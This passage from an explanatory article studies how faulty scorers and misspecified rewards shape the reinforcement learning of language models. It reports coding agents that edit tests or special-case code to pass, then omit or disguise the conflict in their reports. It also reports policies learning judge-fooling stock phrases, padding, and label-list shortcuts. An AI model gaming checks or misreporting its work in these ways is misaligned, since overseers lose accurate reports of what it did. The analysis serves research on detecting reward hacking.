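AISI also applied a stricter standard than acknowledgment, since a model could describe its action accurately and still call it acceptable. The results could both hold because training and a detailed request make reports much more reliable, or because long hacking tasks are harder to report on than OpenAI's tests. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same model on the same tasks, with and without confession training. For now, OpenAI's result doesn't justify trusting an ordinary model's answer when someone asks whether it cheated.

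Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all the silence. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted only if every test passed. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. Five other models cheated in 467 attempts in total, either by editing the tests or by changing their code to pass the contradictory one.

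The agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning in 97 percent of those 467 attempts, but only 30 percent of the final reports explained it clearly. In 34 percent of the attempts, the agent recognized the conflict but its report omitted it or misrepresented the code. Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 84 percent of the attempts in which it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did.

Ozer and Nti designed this analysis after reading the transcripts, and two language models coded them, so the exact percentages need confirmation. Nobody asked these agents directly whether they had cheated. But the agents usually had the knowledge that an honest confession requires, which suggests that a reward for reporting could draw on it. When Ozer and Nti added instructions that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the models cheated in 280 attempts.

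Some reports used neutral terms such as "compatibility value" for the special case, without saying that it broke the specification. If a confession scorer counts such phrases as admissions, the policy can learn to write reports that earn the reward but wouldn't alert a reader to the violation.

### Rewards for critiques

A critique is also a set of claims about a response, usually written by another model called a critic. The simplest way to train a critic is to reward it for giving the response the right score, but this doesn't check the critic's reasons. A critic could correctly give the Eiffel Tower answer a middling score while falsely claiming that the date is wrong.

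*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that finds flaws in mathematical proofs and scores them. The critic could earn full reward by giving a proof the same score as experts did, even if it invented the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed equally accurate. The second model supplied both the reward and these ratings, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the critiques improved.

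They also trained the model that writes the proofs to critique its own work, because it tended to call its proofs correct even when the critic could easily find flaws. If both parts follow the required format, the reward is:

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-critique score

The self-critique score depends on how closely the policy's assessment of its proof matches the critic's verdict, and on whether the flaws it names are real. If the critic scores a proof 0, the policy gets a reward of 0.24 for accurately admitting that the proof fails and no reward for claiming that it is correct.

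A single reward covers both the proof and the self-critique, unlike in confession training. In a group where every proof fails, basic GRPO would therefore reinforce a flawed proof if it came with an accurate self-critique. The formula also discourages honesty when the critic is wrong. For example, if the critic misses a flaw and gives the proof 1, claiming the proof is correct can earn the full reward of 1, while admitting the flaw reduces the reward to 0.76. In confession training, the judge reads the admission before deciding whether it is accurate, so the policy can point out what the judge would otherwise have missed.

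Another option is to reward a critic when its advice leads to a better revision. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this reward alone left critics poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and made them too cautious or too aggressive. A capable writer may also improve a response while ignoring the critique.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a judge reads the original response, the critique and the revision together. The critic gets a higher reward if it names a real weakness, the writer follows the advice, and that aspect of the response improves. This critic is meant to guide revisions, unlike critics that choose which criterion to check during training. On writing and research tasks, an 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way produced better results than an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. Larger untrained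 critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but these critiques led to little additional improvement when the same model did the revising.

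## How wrong verdicts steer training

Two scorers that make the same number of mistakes can train very different policies. Random mistakes usually slow training without stopping the policy from improving. But if the policy can learn to cause the mistakes, it may stop improving or get worse, even if the scorer made few mistakes at the start.

### Random errors

Suppose a response deserves a reward of r*, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The scorer credits a fraction a of the wrong responses and rejects a fraction b of the right ones, and nothing else about a response affects its chance of an error. Wrong responses then earn a on average, and right ones earn 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

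expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r*

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward. Every response's expected reward includes a, so the subtraction removes it. What remains is the difference that a perfect scorer would have produced, multiplied by J:

J = 1 − a − b

Suppose a scorer accepts wrong responses at rate a = 0.1 and rejects right ones at rate b = 0.2, so J = 1 − a − b = 0.7. Suppose also that four of ten responses in a group are right. A perfect scorer would put the right ones 0.6 above the group average and the wrong ones 0.4 below it. With the faulty scorer, right responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the group average is 0.38. The right ones are then 0.42 above average and the wrong ones 0.28 below. Both gaps have the same sign as under the perfect scorer but are 70 percent as large.

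If J is 0, for example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, right and wrong responses both earn 0.3 on average, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to prefer either. If J is below 0, wrong responses earn more than right ones and training favors them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows, in a simplified model of training, that wrong answers eventually disappear when J is above 0 and displace right ones when it is below 0. For positive J, the noise mainly affects how long this takes.

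GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards hardly changes the effect of the scorer's errors when four responses in ten are right. But when only one in twenty is right, 70 percent of the responses that this scorer credits are wrong. These wrongly credited responses widen the spread of rewards, and dividing by the larger spread cuts a right response's advantage to about 45 percent of its proper size. The same scorer therefore does more damage on hard prompts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) can correct for random errors exactly in a variant of GRPO without the division, but only approximately with it.

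The formula also works for an average of many verdicts. The Eiffel Tower answer has a precision of 0.75, which this scorer would measure as 0.625 on average. Deleting the false claim would raise the measured average to 0.8, a gain of 0.175 instead of the true 0.25. Random errors on separate claims partly cancel out within a response, which can't happen when a single verdict sets the whole reward.

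A scorer that looks poor can still have a usable J (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate). In *Gaia2*, a test of agents that operate simulated phone apps, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 450 hand-labeled runs. It passed 83 percent of the successful runs, but only 53 percent of the runs it passed had succeeded. It agreed with the labels 72 percent of the time. Together, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 33 percent and a J of about 0.5. If the errors were random, a policy could still learn from this judge, but the average difference in reward between successful and failed runs would be about half what a perfect judge would give.

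### How well the formula holds up

Some experiments roughly match the formula's predictions. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers flipped every reward for 40 percent of the training questions, which makes a and b both 0.4 and J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. When rewards were flipped for half the questions, which makes J 0, the model didn't learn.

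*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates on programming tasks. In the 14 settings where J was at least 0.45, the best score during training was between 0.878 and 0.906. In the one setting where J was 0, it was 0.781. Almost every setting was run only once, and the best score does not show whether performance later declined.

It is less clear whether random false positives do more harm than random false negatives. In code experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, as Gupta and Joshi report them, a J of 0.3 led to a final score of 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did. Correct rewards led to 20.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found no general preference for avoiding one kind of error over the other.

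Other results don't fit the formula. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of questions had flipped rewards, even though the formula predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4. So tolerance for noise depends on the model as well as the scorer, and nobody has shown why this model was so fragile.

Noise can also lower the final result when training uses a KL penalty. The noise weakens the reward that pulls the policy away from the starting model, but the penalty pulls it back as strongly as before. The policy therefore settles closer to the starting model, and longer training won't necessarily close the gap. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random flips lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Part of that drop may come from an unusual setting that let single updates grow too large.

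### Errors the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a scorer to see what a policy would do with them. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the true reward. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with each faulty scorer, then tested them on new questions:

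| Planted error | Qwen, correct answers (%) | OLMo, correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Credits half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Credits any wrong answer within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Credits any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Credits any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

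The two trigger words did different kinds of damage because the policies learned a style of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Every response then earned full reward, so training stopped improving the policies. With "python", they wrote some code and then made up its output. Training reinforced this habit until the policies could barely do the task.

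Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain the trigger, calculate the advantage each would have had under a perfect scorer, and average the results. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. To test the idea, they trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, crediting any response that contained the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

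| Phrase | Share of responses containing it before training (%) | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The model trained on "reason step by" repeated its instructions over and over and never answered. The phrase "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but did no harm. It was rarer at the start of training, and the policy learned to answer correctly without adopting it.

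How consistently the scorer rewards a trigger also matters. When it credited "python" only half the time, the policies didn't learn to use it, and accuracy rose almost as it would have with a perfect scorer. When it credited "python" 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps.

Arithmetic may explain this. A wrong response that earns 1 with probability s, and 0 otherwise, has an expected advantage, before any division, of s minus the group's average reward. If s is 0.5, that advantage turns negative once the policy averages more than 0.5 by answering properly, and training then discourages the wrong response. The advantage can never be negative when s is 1, because no group can average more than 1. Training therefore doesn't discourage a wrong response that the scorer accepts every time.

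A scorer's error rate before training is a poor predictor of how its mistakes will affect the policy. The scorer that credited near misses accepted answers on either side of the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. The new scorer made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse policies, especially with OLMo, probably because it pushed every answer in one direction. In both versions, the false positive rate climbed to nearly 100 percent during training.

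False negatives were far less harmful, even in an extreme case where the scorer rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. At first it rejected almost everything, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both then learned the arithmetic. A claim-level scorer that rejects true claims in one format can change a policy's style in the same way. But if it rejects every claim on some subject, whatever the wording, the policy can't learn from those prompts.

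A trigger is also harmless to a policy that never produces it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test on a small Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word during training, and its scores rose as they would have with a perfect scorer.

### Judges that credit empty answers

Real judges make errors of this kind without anyone planting them. A single symbol, or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning without giving any, can make a language model accept a response. Gupta and Joshi report that such strings had average false positive rates of 80.6 percent with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 66.8 percent with Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6 percent with GPT-4o; larger judges did not reliably have lower rates.

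Policies can learn to produce these strings without being shown them. In one training run, 94 percent of the outputs came to consist of a stock opening phrase. In another experiment, with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics, five of ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty answers. All ten runs used the same judge and differed only in their random seed, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

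These triggers combine the worst properties of the planted ones: they work on almost any prompt, earn reward nearly every time, and replace the answer instead of adding to it. A developer can check for them with little effort by giving the scorer an empty response and a few stock openers for each of several hundred criteria. The scorer should mark every positive criterion as failed.

That check can miss subtler weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with rewards from a model that scores each step of its reasoning. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43 percent of its gain in reward disappeared, so a large part of what it had learned was to use wording that the scorer rewarded.

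### A weak rubric scorer in training

The Scale AI study measured how this happens with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each set, they trained once with a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs were otherwise set up alike.

Every 25 steps, the current policy answered 300 test prompts. The training scorer and a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged these answers. They used the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between their rewards came from the verdicts.

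To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training scorer credited at a given step but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria are worth 10 points and all three members reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40 percent.

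| Subject | Training scorer | Exploitation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15 and 21, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Between 19 and 28, no upward trend |

The rate at any one checkpoint is hard to interpret because the policy writes new answers each time, so a scorer with purely random errors would newly credit some unmet criteria even if the policy had learned nothing. The rise in the rate is more informative, but it has two possible causes. The policy may be getting better at triggering errors, or it may be running out of real improvements, which would make errors a larger share of the newly credited criteria.

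The policy trained with the weak medical scorer stopped improving. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training scorer's reward kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics and a different grader, rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong scorer reached 0.319 on HealthBench at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

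Making the policy larger didn't reduce exploitation. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with the weak medical scorer, their exploitation rates also started at about 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each configuration was run only once, so some of the details could be due to chance.

The false credits fell into the three types described earlier, in connection with how to word a criterion. The examples here are invented:

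| Scorer's mistake | Share of false credits (%) | Criterion | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | Gives the year of completion and the reason for building the tower | Only the year |
| Treats something implied or missing as stated | 34.6 | States that the tower consists of wrought iron | A remark that Eiffel's company was known for iron bridges |
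| Accepts a related idea or the right topic | 29.4 | Gives the tower's height | A statement that it was once the world's tallest structure |

The most common subtype of false credit, at 32.9 percent, was for a response that met only one of a criterion's two conditions. The weak scorer gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both scorers and at every stage of training. Over time, the policies produced more of the same errors, not new kinds. Language models diagnosed and sorted the cases, so the shares are approximate.

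These errors probably did less damage than a trigger like "python" because they tend to occur in responses that partly succeed. A response that meets half of a compound criterion is usually better than one that meets neither half. In Egashira and colleagues' terms, the conditional advantage is probably positive, which predicts a stall rather than a collapse. The medical run with the weak scorer roughly fits this.

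A stronger medical scorer fixed only part of the problem. Judges comparing answers without a rubric still preferred the starting model to the policy trained with that scorer.

### Errors that change the ranking

Mahmoud and colleagues could check their scorers only against a panel of stronger models, which can itself be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can calculate the truth exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A 4-billion-parameter policy model must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. The true reward combines precision and recall over the cited features, so the explanation works much like a short list of claims.

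They trained the policy with several faulty scorers while recording the true reward. Before training, they also measured each scorer's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half an error. The policy started at a true reward of 0.73:

| Scorer | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
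| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.03 | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Checks recall only | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 15 percent of the time | 0.14 | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision itself | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The clearest reward hacking occurred with the fifth scorer. Citing extra features never makes an explanation insufficient, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three decided the outcome. The scorer's reward reached 0.94 while the true reward fell to 0.67. The recall-only scorer also led the policy to pad. Strictly, both rewards are misspecified because they leave out precision, but they affect training much as a scorer that wrongly accepts every extra claim would.

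The scorer that checked only the decision failed in another way. Almost every response got the decision right, so whole groups of responses earned the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Some large scoring errors did no harm. One scorer was missing one of the access rules and scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average by the end of training, but the policies trained with it still reached 0.88 and 0.84. It mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. A language model judge that ranked explanations well also did no measurable harm in the one run that used it.

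Random noise did more damage here than the formula for J suggests. A 15 percent error on each feature gives a J of 0.7, but the policies ended below their starting point. With ten features, about 80 percent of responses contain at least one misreading, and precision and recall don't change in proportion to those errors. Without a limit on the size of each training update, the same noise drove the true reward down to 0.08. A noise level that is safe for scoring whole answers may therefore be unsafe for scoring individual claims.

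Arunkumar and colleagues propose that the harm depends on selection error, on how many training steps carry any signal, and on whether the scorer tends to mark too high or too low. In their first set of runs, scorers that marked too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that marked too low, for the same amount of misranking. When they repeated the work with different software and models, the scorer that encouraged padding did harm in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven. But the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and they couldn't explain the difference, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

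### Errors that work on one prompt or on many

A mistake can earn reward every time and still do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks from a public collection. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs pass. Another group instead used about a hundred extra tests per task. A wrong program that passes the original tests will pass them on every attempt, so these false positives are as consistent as Egashira and colleagues' triggers.

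The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, models trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.2 points ahead, and the data ruled out a gap much above 0.75. The share of false positives started at its long-run level and didn't grow over 400 training steps. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes without teaching new ones. Two other model families gave similar results, although all the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

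A phrase that fools a judge can be reused across tasks, but a wrong program that passes one task's tests is unlikely to pass the next task's. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether this difference affects training in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the scorer accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the false positive rate constant and varied the number of problems that shared the same wrong answer from 1 to 64.

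Before training, about 13 percent of the answers the scorer accepted were wrong. When the scorer accepted a different mistake for each problem, training reduced that share to 2.5 percent, and the model got 97 percent of the problems right. When it accepted the same mistake for every problem, the share after training was 16 percent and accuracy was 84 percent.

The reason is that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes an answer more likely on one prompt can make it more likely on others. Suppose the scorer accepts a certain wrong answer on a fraction u of prompts, and the average reward is V. The answer's advantage, before any division, is 1 − V where the scorer accepts it and −V where it doesn't. If the model is equally likely to give the answer everywhere, the average push is:

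u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With an average reward of 0.6, an answer that works on 30 percent of prompts gets a push of −0.3, and one that works on 90 percent gets +0.3. This average rises as the policy improves, so training can encourage a trick early on and suppress it later. Li and colleagues derive this result under further simplifying assumptions. They confirmed the role of shared parameters by giving each problem its own set of parameters, after which the number of problems sharing a mistake made almost no difference.

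Their results follow the formula only roughly. When all the problems shared one mistake, the share of accepted wrong answers at the end of ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 percent, with the median slightly below the starting level. With larger training steps, the shared mistake clearly became dominant. At every step size that let training settle, hacking increased with the number of problems sharing a mistake, but the step size determined whether hacking ended above or below its starting level.

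This suggests sorting a claim-level scorer's errors by how widely they apply. If the scorer accepts the false claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, the error yields undeserved reward on a handful of prompts. If it accepts any claim that opens with "Official records confirm that", the error does so on every prompt, and fixing it first does more good than fixing many isolated factual mistakes. Li and colleagues found that two corrections could remove the same number of errors from a scorer but lead to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

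### Why some studies find imperfect scorers good enough

The claim that an imperfect scorer is good enough rests mainly on tests with randomly flipped rewards, while the reports of collapse come from errors that a policy can reliably trigger. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the best result in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* stayed within 2 points of a clean run when up to 15 percent of groups had flipped rewards. But the paper also trained policies with language models as scorers, and the choice of scorer then mattered a great deal. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter scorer and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

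The effect of random errors also depends on how they are distributed. In the same study, flipping the verdicts on 10 percent of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than flipping them for 15 percent of whole groups did. Judging each response separately produces individual errors, so the smaller drop measured for whole groups may not apply.

A third case, between random flips and usable triggers, is a scorer whose mistakes match the policy's own. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model tended to give. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Training rewarded these wrong answers from the start because the model was already producing them. A claim-level scorer built from the same base model as the policy could have this problem,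 since both may have learned the same false facts.

### When the reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out exactly when a faulty scorer makes training counterproductive. Let p be the share of responses the scorer accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the scorer never rejects a right answer, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 and q from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward rises by 0.1, but the share of correct responses falls from 45 to 42 percent.

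In general, if p and q are changing at rates p′ and q′, correctness falls when:

p × q′ > (1 − q) × p′

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because the scorer accepts more responses overall. Moya and colleagues identify two forces that raise q. One grows with q, because rewarded wrong responses contribute more to each update as they become common. The other arises when the features that distinguish right answers from rejected ones are even stronger in accepted wrong ones. If accurate descriptions of the tower tend to contain more figures than rejected ones, and fabricated descriptions that pass contain more still, then training toward more figures will favor the fabrications. This second force can also lower q and limit hacking.

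They also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. If a scorer has credited a thousand claims, its verdicts are the same whether all of them are true or 200 are false. The policy therefore receives the same rewards, changes in the same way and leaves the same logs in both cases, so an alarm that relies only on those logs must go off equally often in each.

In practice, a developer who reads the responses will notice if they are empty or all begin with the same phrase. This works because the developer already knows that an empty answer is wrong, and the theorem excludes such outside knowledge. To catch a fluent false claim about an unfamiliar subject, someone has to check it against a better source than the scorer. The correction to training that Moya and colleagues propose relies on such checks.

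## When the verdicts are right and the reward is still wrong

A misspecified reward can train the wrong behavior even when the scorer makes no mistakes. To distinguish this from scorer error, a developer can imagine a perfect scorer and ask whether worse answers would still earn more reward than better ones. Some factuality rewards had this problem and encouraged short answers and irrelevant padding.

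### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) its average reward under the true goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy but takes the policy further from the goal. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. The reward counts only the attic:

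| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

If the reward also counted the bedroom, no choice of rooms would produce such a reversal. In this example, the reward can safely leave things out if together they are worth no more than any single thing it counts. Likewise, if the five facts about the Eiffel Tower matter equally, a list of required facts can safely omit one of them. If it omits two, an answer that gives only one listed fact earns more than an answer that gives only the two omitted facts.

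This safety disappears when a policy acts partly at random, as language models do. Suppose the reward counts the attic and the bedroom. One robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic 40 percent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first earns 0.5 and the second 0.4, but they are worth 0.5 and 1.4 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every such random policy is possible, the only proxies that can't be hacked are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does and those that give every policy the same reward. (A goal that values all policies equally is the other trivial exception.)

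Almost every practical reward is hackable by this definition, so we can't use it to tell which rewards will cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would technically expose a flaw in a dishwashing reward, but training is very unlikely to produce such a robot.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argued for a less strict definition, with a threshold for how low the true reward must fall before it counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting definition, under which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward for some reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the model before training, a developer can roughly check for this by seeing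 whether training made the model worse.

### Rubrics that mostly reward presence

Mahmoud and colleagues made this comparison for the medical policy they trained with their strong scorer. Their reference panel of three models compared the policy's answers with the starting model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent without it. The same panel made both comparisons, so a difference in judging ability can't explain the reversal.

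Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

To explain this, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the rubrics rewarded. A presence criterion gives credit for including something, such as the year the tower was finished. An absence criterion gives credit for avoiding a fault, such as calling it the world's tallest structure. In the four-criterion Eiffel Tower rubric, presence criteria carry five of the eight points and the absence criterion carries three. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts, presence criteria carried 90.2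 percent of the weight and absence criteria carried 8.6 percent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

The policy improved on presence criteria, which carried most of the points. The weighted share of these it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

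Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the answers may have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

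This affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. The judges rated answers by their number of errors, with the lowest rating for five or more, so a longer answer could score lower even if its error rate per claim was no higher. Their instructions also required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, where each false claim could do harm. But judges with other instructions might have preferred the starting model less often, and no doctors took part in the comparison.

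Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, but their evidence is correlational because they didn't train another policy on rebalanced rubrics with everything else unchanged. The scorer's remaining errors may also have contributed. Across their four training runs, switching from the weak scorer to the strong one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

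The same policy's overall rating, which judges gave without a rubric, fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts. Length is a more likely reason for the smaller drop than HealthBench's rubrics, since answers to these prompts grew to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the smaller effects on these prompts as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 76.1 percent of their weight on presence and 22.5 percent on absence. But the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't use them for the overall rating, so they can't explain its smaller drop.

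The earlier experiments in which penalties failed to raise HealthBench scores don't settle the question either. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer contains, so its score could miss much of the harm the judges found here.

### Exact checkers that test the wrong thing

Scoring with a program instead of a language model doesn't prevent misspecification. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

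The checker runs the model's output as a small program and tests whether it labels every train correctly. A model can pass without finding a rule by writing "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" and so on. The checker correctly reports that the labels match, but matching labels were only meant to be evidence that the model had found the rule.

Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and cars, leaving their colors and other properties alone, and checking the same output again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't, so they call an output a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano produced 184 shortcuts and found a valid rule only 3 percent of the time. The larger GPT-5 produced one shortcut. Over 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning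 effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Some shortcuts were phrased as rules, such as "a train is eastbound if it contains car 0_1 or car 10_1". Helff and colleagues think this suggests pressure to hide the exploit. But the prompt asked for a rule, so the model may just have been following the format.

The models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without automatically checked rewards took no shortcuts. This is weak evidence that such rewards cause shortcuts, because the classification of OpenAI's models is presumed and two Olmo 3 models trained with such rewards also took none. A later Olmo model with longer reinforcement learning took 13 shortcuts.

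The training experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with new names. They scored both copies on both checks, with a maximum reward of 10. For the copy rewarded by the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the check with new names leveled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. They ran each version once and used only this kind of puzzle.

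Unit tests have a similar weakness, because they show only that a program works on the inputs tested. In the earlier experiment with weak tests, Zhang audited all 2,821 cases in one model's training where a rewarded program failed the larger test suite. The audit confirmed a bug in only about 48 percent of them, so failing the larger suite didn't prove that a program was wrong either.

Formal proofs have the strictest checkers. Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies that a proof establishes a statement written in its formal language. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean can't verify that this statement expresses the problem someone meant to pose. Suppose a problem concerns every whole number between 5 and 50, but the formal version specifies numbers "greater than 50 and less than 5". No number fits, so any claim about all such numbers is trivially true. A policy would earn full reward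 for a valid proof of the formal version without solving the intended problem.

Such mistakes occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A reward can also be misspecified by scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes guessing the best strategy, however unsure the model is.

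Suppose a policy has to give the exact date the Eiffel Tower opened to the public, and its best guess has a 20 percent chance of being right. Its expected scores are:

| Scoring rule | Guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
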